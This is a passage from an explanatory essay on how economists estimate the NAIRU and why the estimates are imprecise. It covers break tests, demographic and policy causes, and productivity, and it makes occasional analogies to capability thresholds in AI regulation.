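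With that setting, the NAIRU falls from 6.0 percent in the mid-1950s to 5.3 percent around 1962, rises to about 6.5 percent between 1978 and 1982, and declines to 5.6 percent by mid-1996. The last figure uses the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. It would be 5.4 percent with a price index for consumer spending and 5.8 percent with a version of the consumer price index. The treatment of shocks matters more than the choice of index. When Gordon leaves out the shocks, the NAIRU for the late 1970s is about 7 percent, because the equation then attributes inflation that came from oil and food to the labour market.

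Staiger and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the steps as well, using a similar model. The best fit was a step size of exactly zero, meaning a NAIRU that never moved. They warn against taking this literally, because such estimates can be zero even when the true steps are small but nonzero. Gordon likewise finds that his different paths for U* explain inflation about equally well, so he chooses between them by smoothness, which he describes as an economic criterion rather than a statistical one. His estimate of how far the NAIRU moved therefore depends in part on how far he thought it could reasonably move.

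The method has spread despite these difficulties. *The Concept, Policy Use and Measurement of Structural Unemployment* is a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It uses a Phillips curve to estimate a moving NAIRU for 21 OECD countries, but acknowledges "considerable uncertainty and controversy" about the measurement.

### How precise the estimates are

Until the mid-1990s, economists almost never published a margin of error for the NAIRU. Staiger and colleagues calculated one for dozens of versions of the Phillips curve. Their typical estimate for 1990 is 6.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.1 to 7.7 percent. Gordon puts average unemployment in 1988–90 at roughly 5.2 percent, so unemployment around that time could have been almost exactly at the NAIRU or about 2.5 points below it.

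The table gives some of their results from monthly data. The "smooth curve" model lets the NAIRU change gradually, and the models with breaks let it jump twice, at dates estimated in the regression.

| Model of the NAIRU | January 1970 | January 1980 | January 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.2 (4.7 to 8.3) | 6.2 (4.7 to 8.3) | 6.2 (4.7 to 8.3) |
| Smooth curve | 5.4 (4.1 to 8.1) | 7.3 (5.3 to 8.8) | 6.2 (4.2 to 8.9) |
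| Two breaks | 5.1 (4.1 to 6.3) | 8.8 (7.2 to 12.8) | 6.2 (4.3 to 7.2) |
| Two breaks, with another measure of expected inflation | 8.4 (6.9 to 13.9) | 8.4 (6.9 to 13.9) | 6.0 (3.4 to 7.2) |

The first three rows assume that people expect the latest inflation rate to continue. The last row assumes that they forecast inflation from its behaviour over the previous twelve months, which raises the estimate for 1970 from 5.1 to 8.4 percent. The choice of assumption also affects whether the NAIRU seems to have moved. Using the smooth curve, Staiger and colleagues could not reject a constant NAIRU under the first assumption but easily rejected it under the second.

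They also tried quarterly data, other price indexes, unemployment among men only, and surveys of professional forecasters. Most of the intervals were about as wide, and some were much wider. With quarterly data and the GDP deflator, the interval for a constant NAIRU ran from 1.9 to 10.0 percent. They got a narrow interval for 1990, from 5.8 to 6.6 percent, by combining survey forecasts with two years of past inflation and a flexible NAIRU, but they think this model had enough freedom to fit chance patterns in a fairly short sample.

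Gordon rejects the range of 5.1 to 7.7 percent on economic grounds. He argues that if the NAIRU had been 5.1 percent since 1987, inflation would not have risen between 1987 and 1990, because unemployment never went below that rate. If it had been 7.7 percent, inflation would not have fallen between 1990 and 1993, because unemployment never went above that rate. This is a good argument against the two ends of the range, provided that no unmeasured shock moved inflation in those years. But it does not rule out values inside the range, such as 5.5 or 7 percent, because unemployment was at times below and at times above each of them. To exclude those values, Gordon has to rely on how fast inflation rose and fell, and therefore on the slope. He considers only one model and sets aside the uncertainty about its coefficients, arguing that they have stayed fairly stable as new data arrived.

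In a comment printed with the paper by Staiger and colleagues, the economist Alan Krueger suggested retitling it "We Don't Know What the Natural Rate Is, and Neither Do You." He calculated that it would take another 126 years of data to estimate the NAIRU to within half a point either way. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so economists, who then had 42 years of data, would need four times as much to halve the margin. Even that would be enough only if the economy stayed the same in the meantime. If the NAIRU drifts, old observations become less useful as new ones come in.

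The imprecision matters most for policies that depend on the exact level of the NAIRU. Staiger and colleagues warn against a "trigger strategy", in which the central bank does nothing until unemployment reaches the NAIRU and then responds vigorously. Under that strategy, it would matter greatly whether the bank set the trigger at 5 percent or 7. They suggest that the bank could instead respond to recent changes in unemployment, which doesn't require estimating the NAIRU. Compute thresholds for AI are also trigger rules, since a developer's duties begin at a fixed number of operations.

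### Dividing by an uncertain slope

The NAIRU is hard to estimate precisely partly because it is a ratio, the constant divided by the slope, and a ratio becomes erratic when its denominator may be close to zero. With a constant of 3.8, a slope of 0.63 gives a NAIRU of 6.0 percent, a slope of 0.5 gives 7.6 percent and a slope of 0.2 gives 19 percent. In practice, errors in the estimated constant and slope tend to go in the same direction, which keeps the ratio steadier than in this example, but only when the slope is well away from zero.

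The usual textbook method, the delta method, treats the ratio as if it were roughly a straight-line function of the two coefficients and puts a symmetrical margin around the estimate. Staiger and colleagues prefer to test one possible NAIRU at a time. For each candidate U₀, they ask whether the predicted change in inflation at that unemployment rate could be zero. In the simplest case, this means calculating

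(constant − slope × U₀) / (standard error of the top line)

If the result lies between about −2 and 2, U₀ stays in the 95 percent confidence set. Otherwise it is out.

As candidates move further from the unemployment rates in the data, the numerator and denominator of this fraction both grow, and uncertainty about the slope comes to dominate the denominator. Ignoring its sign, the fraction approaches the slope divided by its standard error. If that ratio is more than about 2, candidates far enough away fail the test, and the confidence set for the NAIRU has two ends. If it is less, distant candidates pass however far away they are, so the set is unbounded exactly when the slope cannot be distinguished from zero.

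The textbook method does not show this, because its intervals always have two finite ends. Staiger and colleagues simulated an economy with a slope of only 0.03. The textbook intervals should have contained the true NAIRU in 95 percent of trials but did so in 64 percent. Intervals from the candidate-by-candidate method contained it in 94 percent.

In one of their quarterly models, the estimated slope was 0.084, with a standard error of 0.124. They report a confidence interval of −35 to 54 percent for the NAIRU in early 1970. Even this absurd interval seems too narrow, because with a slope this uncertain, the true confidence set is unbounded. The reported endpoints lie six textbook standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is probably where their search stopped.

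A weak slope isn't the only source of imprecision. Staiger and colleagues also estimated the NAIRU from unemployment alone, as the level to which unemployment tends to return, and the interval for a constant NAIRU was still 4.7 to 7.5 percent. Forecasters can also use unemployment to predict inflation without knowing the NAIRU. If inflation responds mainly to changes in unemployment and hardly to its level, a fall from 7 to 6 percent helps predict inflation even though nobody knows which rate would keep inflation steady.

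The constructed model of AI harm has the same weakness. In the example, society tolerates nine times the original harm, so the capability threshold K* is ln(9)/b, where b measures how strongly capability raises an attacker's success rate. With b at 0.11, K* is 20 points. If trials could establish b only to within 0.06 either way, K* could be anywhere from 13 to 44 points. If the margin were 0.11, the range would start at 10 points and have no upper limit. A small trial that failed to find any effect of capability would therefore leave the threshold unknown, rather than show that it is high.

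### Tests for structural breaks

Ball and Mankiw's filter and the models of Staiger and colleagues let U* move but keep the slope fixed. Krueger was surprised that nobody let the slope change as well. It could change if, for example, wages made up a larger share of costs, because the same pay rise would then add more to prices. Tests for structural breaks can also check for changes in the slope.

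The simplest is the Chow test, which needs a date chosen in advance. The economist fits one regression to the whole period, then separate regressions to the years before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared misses:

F = [(misses of one regression − misses of two) / k] / [misses of two / (n − 2k)]

Here k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. Two regressions always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Gordon split his data at the start of 1975 and got an F of 1.51, just below the 1.57 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. But the test covers 28 coefficients together, so it could easily miss a real change in one or two of them, and a significant result would not have shown which ones had changed.

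A Chow test also misleads if the economist picks the date after looking at the data. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5 percent. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic at every plausible date and taking the largest. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large that maximum has to be to count as evidence of a break, for a wide class of models. It has to be larger than the statistic from a single Chow test, to make up for the search.

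When there may be several breaks, economists often use a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron that divides the sample into segments, fits a regression to each, and chooses the break dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. The computation is manageable because a sample of T observations contains at most T(T + 1)/2 different segments (Casini and Perron 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). For 41 yearly observations, that is 861. A computer can evaluate each segment once and then look for the best combination. One can also let only some coefficients change, which makes the test for breaks more sensitive if the others really were constant.

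Staiger and colleagues used a shortcut, finding the best single break first and then a second one. In the first of their two-break models, the NAIRU jumps from 5.1 to 8.8 percent in August 1973 and falls to 6.2 percent in April 1980. That period begins just before one major oil shock and ends during another. The model controls for food and energy prices, but some of the 8.8 percent may still reflect the effect of a supply shock that the controls missed.

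The break dates are also uncertain. Casini and Perron explain that large breaks are easier to date than small ones, but that a longer sample doesn't make the estimated date converge on the true one. Only observations near a break help date it, so more data from the 1990s does little to settle whether a break came in 1973 or 1975. The standard confidence intervals for a break date are too short when the break is small. An alternative method gives intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately. But when the regression includes past values of the variable it explains, as Phillips curves usually do with inflation, those intervals can cover the whole sample, even for large breaks.

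*Breaks in the Phillips Curve* (Smith, Timmermann and Wright, 2023) reports that these tests also have little power when applied to a single national series. The paper pools price data from many American industries for 1959 to 2022, lets the slope change, and finds that the curve became steeper around 1972 and flatter in 2001. A method with a fixed slope would have to attribute the 2001 flattening to something else. If the curve bends, so that inflation responds more strongly when unemployment is very low, a move into that range will look like a break even though the relation has not changed. *Nonlinear Phillips Curves* (Smith, Timmermann and Wright, 2024) therefore estimates bends and breaks together, using regional data. Gordon had found no statistically significant bends in national data up to 1996.

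### The end of the sample

These tests are weakest for the most recent years, which policymakers usually care about most. The regressions before and after a break each need enough observations to estimate their coefficients, so economists exclude possible break dates near the beginning and end of the sample. Excluding 15 percent at each end is common, according to Andrews (2003). For yearly data from 1960 to 2000, this is about six years at each end, so the test could not place a break after about 1994. It would miss a sharp fall in the NAIRU in the late 1990s or give it the wrong date. Staiger and colleagues excluded only 7 percent, but that still came to about three years.

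Some tests can look for breaks closer to the end of the sample. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* rescales the test statistic so that the search can include every date. Andrews's *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* covers cases with very few observations after the suspected break, perhaps only one. The Chow test has a version for these cases, but it is reliable only if the errors are independent and normally distributed, among other conditions. Andrews's version works under much weaker conditions.

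Such a test can show that recent observations are unusual but not what has changed, because one observation is not enough to estimate both a new constant and a new slope. Even detecting a change is hard when the threshold has moved only a little. Suppose the NAIRU is 6.1 percent and unemployment stays at 5.6 percent for a year. With Ball and Mankiw's slope, inflation should rise by about 0.3 points, but Gordon's equation typically misses a single quarter's annualized inflation by 0.9 points. A year or two of steady inflation in the mid-1990s was therefore weak evidence against the old NAIRU. An AI threshold that is two or three years old has a similarly short record, and there are no monthly figures for harm.

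### The same estimate from two different causes

A hypothetical example shows how a threshold that has moved can look like one that is nearly useless. Suppose the old regression had a constant of 3.8 and a slope of 0.63, which put the NAIRU at 6.0 percent. In a new period, unemployment averages 4.9 percent and the average change in inflation is zero, with a standard error of 0.2 points. The slope estimated for that period has a standard error of 0.10.

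In the first case, the slope is still 0.63 and the constant has fallen to 3.1. The new NAIRU is 3.1/0.63, or 4.9 percent, and the candidate-by-candidate method gives a range of about 4.2 to 5.6 percent. The old value of 6.0 percent is outside that range, so the central bank can tell that the threshold has moved and roughly where it is now.

In the second case, the slope has fallen to 0.10 and the constant to 0.49. The estimated NAIRU is 0.49/0.10, again 4.9 percent. But the slope is only one standard error from zero, and no candidate fails the test. The data are compatible with a NAIRU of 2 percent, a NAIRU of 15 percent, or no NAIRU at all.

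A method that keeps the slope at 0.63 would show a fall to 4.9 percent in both cases. This is a serious limitation of the filter and the fixed-slope models, because any failure of the old threshold appears in them as a move in the threshold. Telling the cases apart requires estimating the slope again from the new period alone, which takes time. Suppose inflation scatters around the line and unemployment varies from year to year, each with a standard deviation of one point. Ten yearly observations then give the slope a standard error of about 0.32, three times as large as in the example. An estimated slope of 0.10 would be compatible with both zero and the old value of 0.63. If the central bank keeps unemployment nearly constant, the standard error will be larger still.

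A less formal check is whether the estimated NAIRU swings too widely for changes in the economy to explain. Gordon thinks the estimate for the United States since the Second World War passes, because it ranges only from 5.3 to 6.5 percent. He concedes that estimates for the Great Depression and for many European countries in recent years fail, because they mostly follow actual unemployment. The check is sensible, but Gordon let the NAIRU move only in small steps, which helped keep the American range narrow. Anyone using the check should see whether the estimate still passes with larger steps.

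### Dates without causes

Most estimates put the American NAIRU higher around 1980 than in the 1960s or the 1990s. Ball and Mankiw find this with a filter, and Gordon finds it with a random walk. The models of Staiger and colleagues that let the NAIRU vary generally put it one to two points higher in 1980 than in 1970 or 1990. These methods smooth the data in different ways, so the pattern is unlikely to come from any one of them. But they all use much the same inflation and unemployment figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. The estimates are much less reliable about whether the later fall began in the early 1980s or the mid-1990s, which matters for explaining why the NAIRU fell.

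None of these equations includes a cause for changes in the NAIRU. Ball and Mankiw's U* is what remains of the shifts in the Phillips curve after the filter removes the short-lived ones, and Gordon's NAIRU moves in random steps. Staiger and colleagues made the NAIRU depend on labour-market variables, including the shares of teenagers, women and nonwhite workers in the labour force, union membership, the minimum wage, unemployment benefits, and how quickly people leave unemployment. This did not make the estimates more precise. In the monthly data, only the speed at which people left unemployment was statistically significant by itself, and in the quarterly data, only the share of teenagers was.

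## Measured causes: age structure, labour policy and productivity

Economists looked for causes of the changes in the American NAIRU among things that were already measured for other purposes. The candidates included the ages of workers, the number of people in prison or on disability benefits, the size of the temporary-help industry, and output per hour of work. By Ball and Mankiw's smoother estimate, the changes to be explained were a rise of 1.4 percentage points between 1960 and 1979 and a fall of 1.9 points between 1979 and 2000.

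### Holding the age structure fixed

Young people are unemployed more often than older people. Between 1960 and 2000, unemployment averaged 12.2 percent among American workers aged 16 to 24 and 4.4 percent among those aged 25 and over. The younger group's share of the labour force rose from 17 percent in 1960 to 24 percent in 1978, when most of the baby boom generation had reached working age, then fell to 16 percent in 2000.

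The overall unemployment rate is a weighted average:

unemployment rate = sum of (group's share of the labour force × group's unemployment rate)

The overall unemployment rate can therefore change even if no group's rate does. If the two averages above had stayed constant, overall unemployment would have been 5.7 percent in 1960, 6.3 percent in 1978 and 5.6 percent in 2000.

Perry weighting, named after the economist George Perry, removes this effect by holding each group's share of the labour force fixed and letting only its unemployment rate vary. This gives the unemployment rate the country would have had if the make-up of its labour force had never changed. Ball and Mankiw calculate it from 14 groups defined by age and sex, using each group's average share over 1960–2000, and then estimate the NAIRU from the adjusted series. The adjustment shrinks the NAIRU's rise from 1.4 points to 0.9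 and its fall from 1.9 points to 1.3, so the changing mix of workers explains about a third of each movement. Katz and Krueger (1999), in *New Trend in Unemployment?*, get similar figures for unemployment itself. They estimate that age structure added 0.63 points between 1960 and 1979 and subtracted 0.69 points between 1979 and 1998.

Age structure has an advantage over most other explanations, because inflation in 1975 cannot have affected the number of births in 1955. Economists could also foresee the change. In *The Impact of Young Workers on the Aggregate Labor Market* (2001), Shimer recalls that Perry predicted in 1970 that the baby boomers would raise unemployment over the next decade.

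Age structure explains less of the fall in unemployment in the 1990s. Katz and Krueger compare the peaks of economic expansions so that recessions do not distort the result. Unemployment was 0.5 percentage points lower at the 1989 peak than at the 1979 peak, and age structure explains essentially all of that drop. By 1998 unemployment had fallen another 0.8 points, of which age structure explains only about 0.2.

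Gordon had helped to establish the age explanation, but when he tested it in the late 1980s, he found that the ageing of the baby boomers had not lowered the NAIRU. He then set the NAIRU in his textbook at 6.0 percent for every year after 1978, a choice he called arbitrary. Shimer (1999), in *Why Is the U.S. Unemployment Rate So Much Lower?*, thinks Gordon gave up on the age explanation too quickly, because the very high unemployment of the early 1980s was temporary. Gordon's later estimates, which let the NAIRU drift, put it lower in the mid-1990s than around 1980.

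### When the groups' own rates respond

Shimer found that when an age group grew, its unemployment rate rose relative to everyone else's. The baby boom therefore raised overall unemployment both by adding young workers and by making it harder for each of them to stay employed. Perry weighting counts only the first effect, because it assumes that a group's unemployment rate does not depend on the group's size.

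To include both, Shimer assumes that the baby boom did not affect unemployment among prime-age workers. He attributes to demographics every movement in the overall rate that prime-age unemployment cannot explain. By this measure, the baby boom raised unemployment by 1.9 percentage points between 1954 and 1980 and lowered it by 1.5 points between 1980 and 1993. These effects are much larger than Perry weighting gives, but the method would also count as demographic anything else that hurt young workers in particular, such as a higher minimum wage. It doesn't explain the late 1990s either, since the demographic effect raised unemployment by about 0.3 points in the five years after 1993.

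Shimer also shows that a simple correlation between the youth share and unemployment is weak evidence of cause. When he regresses unemployment on the share of the working-age population aged 16 to 24, the decline in that share since 1976 accounts for a 1.3-point drop in unemployment. If "young" means under 35 instead, the figure is 2.7 points. The youth share rose once and fell once in the period, as did many other things, so the correlation could reflect one of those instead.

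Lawrence Summers had objected in 1986 that if economists adjust for age because young workers have high unemployment, they should also adjust for education, because workers with little schooling have high unemployment too. Americans became much better educated in the 1960s and 1970s, which by the same reasoning should have cut unemployment by about a percentage point, more than enough to cancel the effect of the baby boom. Adjusting for both would make the rise in the NAIRU harder to explain. Shimer finds the same problem after 1979. Unemployment fell by 1.06 points, but changes in age and education together should have lowered it by more than 1.7.

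Shimer answers that education fails the assumption behind the method. Employers may care about how much schooling applicants have relative to each other, in which case they ask for more when everyone has more. And as more people finish high school, those who don't are increasingly the ones who would have struggled to find work anyway. If either argument is right, unemployment among high-school dropouts should rise as their numbers shrink, and Shimer finds that it did. This finding gives some support to his choice to adjust for age but not education, although he made that choice after seeing which adjustment worked.

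Shimer (2001), however, compared American states and found that a larger share of young people was associated with lower unemployment, perhaps because firms create more jobs where many workers are still looking for a good match. Ball and Mankiw note that, if this is right, Perry weighting overstates the effect of age. But Fallick and Foote (2022), in *The Impact of the Age Distribution on Unemployment*, show that Shimer's result weakens as later years are added to the data and changes sign once the regression includes last year's unemployment and measures of local demand, such as building permits.

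Fallick and Foote's own test covers all age groups. For each state, they calculate how much its age structure would raise unemployment if each age group's rate stayed the same. If Perry's assumption were correct, a one-point rise in this index would eventually raise actual unemployment by one point. They find a larger effect, which supports Shimer's first paper. They also suggest the extra effect might explain why analysts have had to keep lowering their estimates of the natural rate in recent years. Several studies they cite, all using fixed group rates, conclude that ageing has lowered the natural rate further since about 2000.

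Barnichon and Figura (2016), in *Declining Desire to Work and Downward Trends in Unemployment and Participation*, question whether ageing is the main reason unemployment has fallen. They point out that the share of Americans in the labour force has also dropped, to its lowest level in 30 years, and propose that fewer people want to work. People who don't want a job don't look for one, so they don't count as unemployed.

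### Disability benefits and prisons

Government policy can also take people out of the labour force. In 1984 the United States made it easier to qualify for federal disability insurance. By 2001 the share of adults below retirement age who received it had risen by 60 percent, and recipients numbered 5.3 million, according to Autor and Duggan's *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003). They estimate that easier screening, more generous benefits and weak demand for less skilled workers together made high-school dropouts who lost a job twice as likely to leave the labour force. Many of these people would otherwise have been looking for work and counted as unemployed.

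Ball and Mankiw put the effect at 0.65 points between 1984 and 2000. They took that figure from Autor and Duggan's working paper, *The Rise in Disability Recipiency and the Decline in Unemployment* (2001), which gives two-thirds of a point. The published version gives half a point.

Prisons have a similar effect, because the official unemployment rate excludes prisoners. In 1970, 2 of every 1,000 American adults were in prison or jail; by 1998 the figure was 9. Katz and Krueger estimated how many of the additional prisoners would have been unemployed if free. They conclude that the increase since 1985 lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points among men and by 0.1 to 0.2 points overall. Ball and Mankiw use Katz and Krueger's more exact overall figure of 0.17. This estimate omits any lasting harm to prisoners' job prospects after release, which would raise unemployment.

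Neither change made it easier to find a job, and whether they lowered the NAIRU depends on how much the people who left the labour force had been holding down wages. If they were hardly looking for work, employers face the same competition for workers as before, but the official unemployment rate is lower, and so is the rate at which inflation is steady. If they had been competing for jobs as hard as everyone else, their departure would also remove some of the restraint on wages, so unemployment would fall without lowering the NAIRU. Ball and Mankiw assume that people who go to prison or onto disability benefits had not been searching hard. This is plausible, but the estimates of 0.65 and 0.17 points measure effects on unemployment and do not test the assumption.

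Together, disability and prison account for about 0.8 points, or a little over 0.6 with the published disability estimate. Perry weighting leaves 1.3 points of the fall unexplained, so they might account for about half of that. But both changes built up slowly, and only a small part came after 1995. If the NAIRU really dropped sharply in the late 1990s, they cannot be the main reason.

### Job matching, trade and insecurity

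The growth of temporary-help agencies fits the timing of the NAIRU's fall better. The agencies employed under 0.5 percent of American workers in the early 1980s, 1.1 percent in 1989 and 2.2 percent in 1998. They can find temporary work for people who would otherwise be unemployed, and some of these jobs become permanent. Katz and Krueger start from a 1997 survey in which 1.3 million people said they worked for such an agency, 60 percent of them because they could not find anything better. If half of that 60 percent would have been unemployed without the agencies, the unemployment rate would have been about 0.3 percentage points higher.

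The agencies might also restrain wages, since a firm that can easily find substitutes has less need to raise its own staff's pay. Katz and Krueger found that wages grew more slowly in the 1990s in states where the industry was already well developed, such as California and Florida. With this effect included, they estimate that the agencies lowered unemployment by between zero and 0.39 percentage points over the decade. But Ball and Mankiw report that a later study by Staiger and colleagues found no robust relation across states.

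The idea that workers and jobs were finding each other more easily is also hard to square with data from the 1970s. At a given unemployment rate, employers had fewer unfilled vacancies in the 1990s than before, but in the 1970s they had more than in the 1960s. Ball and Mankiw know of nobody who argues that matching got worse in the 1970s, so something else must explain at least the earlier shift.

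A government job-search programme reduced US unemployment, but by far too little to explain much of the change in the NAIRU. In 1993 Congress required the states to identify people likely to run out of unemployment benefits and help them find work. Randomised experiments had already shown that this kind of help shortens unemployment. Katz and Krueger used those results to estimate that the programme prevented between 0.5 million and 4 million weeks of unemployment in 1998, compared with the 322 million weeks that Americans spent unemployed that year. Without the programme, the unemployment rate would have been between 4.51 and 4.56 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

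Foreign trade does not explain the fall in the NAIRU because the timing is wrong. Imports grew most in the 1970s, when the NAIRU rose. They had been only 5 percent of American output in 1950, so if foreign competition lowered the NAIRU, the rate should have fallen fairly steadily for half a century.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested that workers were too worried about losing their jobs to ask for more pay. The decline of unions might explain why: membership among private-sector workers fell from 24.6 percent in 1973 to 9.6 percent in 1998. But unions had been shrinking since the mid-1950s. Also, by 1998 surveys no longer showed unusual job insecurity, although inflation was still low. Katz and Krueger mention that unions may have passed a "tipping point" at which employers could begin to ignore them. A tipping point can make any slow trend fit a sudden change,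 so this explanation needs separate evidence, such as a sudden change in the gap between union and non-union pay.

### Productivity and expected pay

Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grew by an average of 3.3 percent a year in 1948–73, 1.5 percent in 1974–95 and 2.6 percent in 1996–2000. In the early 1980s, economists proposed a link between the slowdown and the rising NAIRU. They returned to the idea in the 1990s, when productivity growth picked up and the NAIRU fell.

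The argument depends on what workers regard as a normal raise. If productivity grows by 3.3 percent a year for a long time, pay can rise 3.3 percent a year faster than prices, and workers come to see that as fair. When productivity growth drops to 1.5 percent, they still ask for 3.3. Firms that grant it have higher costs per unit, so they raise prices faster. Keeping inflation steady then takes higher unemployment, which holds pay demands down to what productivity allows. If productivity growth later rises to 2.6 percent, workers used to 1.5 percent do not immediately ask for the larger raise, so inflation stays steady at a lower unemployment rate.

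In a simple version, with a as the slope of the Phillips curve,

pay growth = expected inflation + A − a(U − U₀)

inflation = pay growth − g

where A is the yearly raise, after inflation, that workers regard as normal, g is productivity growth, and U₀ is the NAIRU when the two are equal. Inflation is steady when it equals expected inflation, which gives

U* = U₀ + (A − g)/a

To measure the gap between g and A, Ball and Mankiw follow a method used by Ball and Robert Moffitt in 2001. They let A move 5 percent of the way towards the latest productivity growth each year. The average growth rates above and a slope of 0.63 then give this path, which is only an illustration:

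| Year | Productivity growth, g | Normal raise, A | Effect on the NAIRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3.3 | 3.3 | none |
| 1974 | 1.5 | 3.3 | +2.9 points |
| 1995 | 1.5 | 2.1 | +1.0 point |
| 1996 | 2.6 | 2.1 | −0.8 points |

The NAIRU starts to decline long before productivity speeds up, because workers gradually get used to smaller raises. Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 1997, and it fits estimates in which the NAIRU peaks around 1980. It also explains why productivity didn't make the NAIRU unusually low in the 1960s, even though productivity grew faster then than in the late 1990s. Growth had been fast since the war, so workers already expected large raises.

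Many journalists offered the simpler explanation that higher productivity cut firms' costs, which let them raise pay without raising prices. Ball and Mankiw point out that this also requires pay to lag behind productivity, because firms would save nothing if both rose at the same rate.

The account matches the direction of the NAIRU's change in both decades and most of the timing. The size of the effect is harder to check. In the illustration, the NAIRU jumps by 2.9 points in 1974, about twice the whole rise that Ball and Mankiw estimate, though their filter would smooth out a jump. Assuming that only half of workers' expectations end up in their pay would halve the effect, but nobody in this work measured those expectations. Ball and Mankiw calculate them from past productivity, using a speed of adjustment they chose. They also compare two smoothed series, each with only a couple of turning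 points in forty years, so the close match rests on two episodes rather than forty independent observations.

Staiger, Stock and Watson (2001), in *Prices, Wages and the U.S. NAIRU in the 1990s*, found that the coefficients of the Phillips curve stayed stable once they allowed for trends in unemployment and productivity growth. This is evidence that the threshold moved and that inflation still responded to unemployment. It also counts against explanations that would have changed those coefficients, such as weaker pricing power or a change in how workers bargain. However, they do not establish what caused the downward trend in unemployment.

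A cause can also be missing from the data when economists first look for it. Gordon (1998) rejected the idea of a "new economy" because measured productivity growth had not sped up significantly in the 1990s. Four years later, Ball and Mankiw had data showing that it had sped up in the middle of the decade, and they made this their leading explanation for the fall in the NAIRU.

### The reversal, and the years after 2000

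Unlike ageing or disability insurance, a productivity speed-up should lower the NAIRU only temporarily. The effect ends once the raises workers expect (A) catch up with productivity growth (g). At the rate Ball and Mankiw use, half of the effect disappears in about 14 years. They concede that it could therefore be called a long supply shock, but they prefer to call it a change in the NAIRU because it lasts for years.

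The years after 2000 provide a third test of the account. If productivity growth had stayed at 2.6 percent, the NAIRU should have crept back up, and if productivity growth slowed, the NAIRU should have risen faster. *The Time-Varying NAIRU in the US Economy (1990-2022)* (Baştav, 2025) applies Ball and Mankiw's approach to this period. The NAIRU rose from 5.3 to 6.4 percent between 2000 and 2010 while productivity growth trended down, which fits the account up to that point.

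The pattern does not hold between 2015 and 2021, when productivity growth rose from 1.2 to 2.6 percent, about as large an increase as in the 1990s, but the NAIRU did not fall. Baştav also finds that the NAIRU follows the growth rate of productivity rather than changes in that rate, which contradicts the idea that workers adjust to whatever they are used to. Baştav argues that only productivity in manufacturing matters, and this declined over the same period. That may be right, but nobody had said so about the 1970s or the 1990s, and confirming it would take a fourth episode. The period is also difficult to use as a test because it ends in the pandemic, which disrupted prices and employment for other reasons. It follows the flattening of the Phillips curve, which Smith and colleagues date to 2001, and that flattening makes any estimate of the NAIRU less certain.

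### Adding up the causes

The effects should not add up to more than the movement they explain. The table compares them for the 1.9-point fall between 1979 and 2000.

| Cause | Points explained | Timing | The rise before 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age structure | 0.6, or more if group rates respond | Mostly before 1990 | Explains 0.5 of 1.4 points |
| Disability insurance | 0.5 to 0.65 | Gradual, from 1984 | Estimates begin in 1984 |
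| Prison | 0.17 | Gradual | Wrong sign, as prisons were filling then too |
| Temporary-help agencies | 0 to 0.4 | Mostly the 1990s | The industry was too small to matter |
| Productivity | No separate estimate | Gradual, then faster from the mid-1990s | Right sign |

The causes other than productivity add up to between 1.3 and 1.8 points. If the fall was gradual, they could explain nearly all of it. If most of the fall came after 1995, they explain much less, and productivity is the best candidate. Which account is right depends largely on when the fall happened, and inflation and unemployment data cannot establish that.

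Age structure has the best evidence of the five causes. It has the right sign in both periods, its effect was predicted in advance, and later work supports it. But it explains only part of each movement. Disability insurance is a strong second for the 1980s and 1990s. Productivity would explain the most if it worked as described, but that explanation failed its most recent test.

### Measured causes for an AI threshold

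The constructed model of AI harm puts the capability threshold K* at 20 points with its original numbers. Anyone who says that such a threshold has moved should be able to point to a change in one of the following, measured without using the harm figures themselves:

- The training compute needed to reach a fixed score on a fixed set of tests (for a compute threshold only, not K*).
- The number of attempted attacks, counted separately for each kind of attacker. Otherwise a change in who attacks, or in which attacks get reported, could look like a change in what AI models add.
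- The share of attempts that defences block, taking account of how many targets actually have them. A filter that stops half of the attacks it meets, but meets only a tenth of them, blocks 5 percent and raises K* by about half a point.
- What people can do without AI, for example the success rate of the group in a trial that gets only a search engine. If that rate goes up, K* comes down.
- How long a new defence works before attackers find a way around it. If the gain is temporary, whoever raises the threshold should also say when they expect to lower it again.

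## Comparisons across regions and the effect of successful prevention

Inflation must still respond to unemployment for a measured cause to explain why the NAIRU moved, and national data often suggest that it hardly does. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates by James Stock and Mark Watson in which one extra percentage point of unemployment went with a fall in inflation of 0.67 points a year in 1960–1983, but only 0.03 points in 2000–2019. A slope that close to zero could mean that the NAIRU was a mistake or that the Federal Reserve had become better at controlling inflation.

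### How good policy flattens the curve

A demand shock is a change in how much people and firms want to spend. If a central bank notices a surge in spending in time, it can raise interest rates enough to cancel it, and then neither unemployment nor inflation moves. *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2019) points out that when a bank does this well, only supply shocks remain in the data.

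Suppose everyone expects 2 percent inflation, U* is 5 percent and the slope is 0.5. Over four years, demand shocks would push unemployment to 4, 6, 4 and 6 percent if the bank did nothing. Supply shocks add 0.4 points to inflation in the first two years and subtract 0.4 points in the last two. The table shows unemployment and then inflation under three policies. Under the third, the bank cancels 60 percent of each demand shock. It also lets unemployment rise by 0.4 points when a supply shock raises inflation and fall by 0.4 points when one lowers it.

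| Year | Bank does nothing | Bank cancels all demand shocks | Bank cancels 60 percent and responds to supply shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0, 2.9 | 5.0, 2.4 | 5.0, 2.4 |
| 2 | 6.0, 1.9 | 5.0, 2.4 | 5.8, 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0, 2.1 | 5.0, 1.6 | 4.2, 2.0 |
| 4 | 6.0, 1.1 | 5.0, 1.6 | 5.0, 1.6 |

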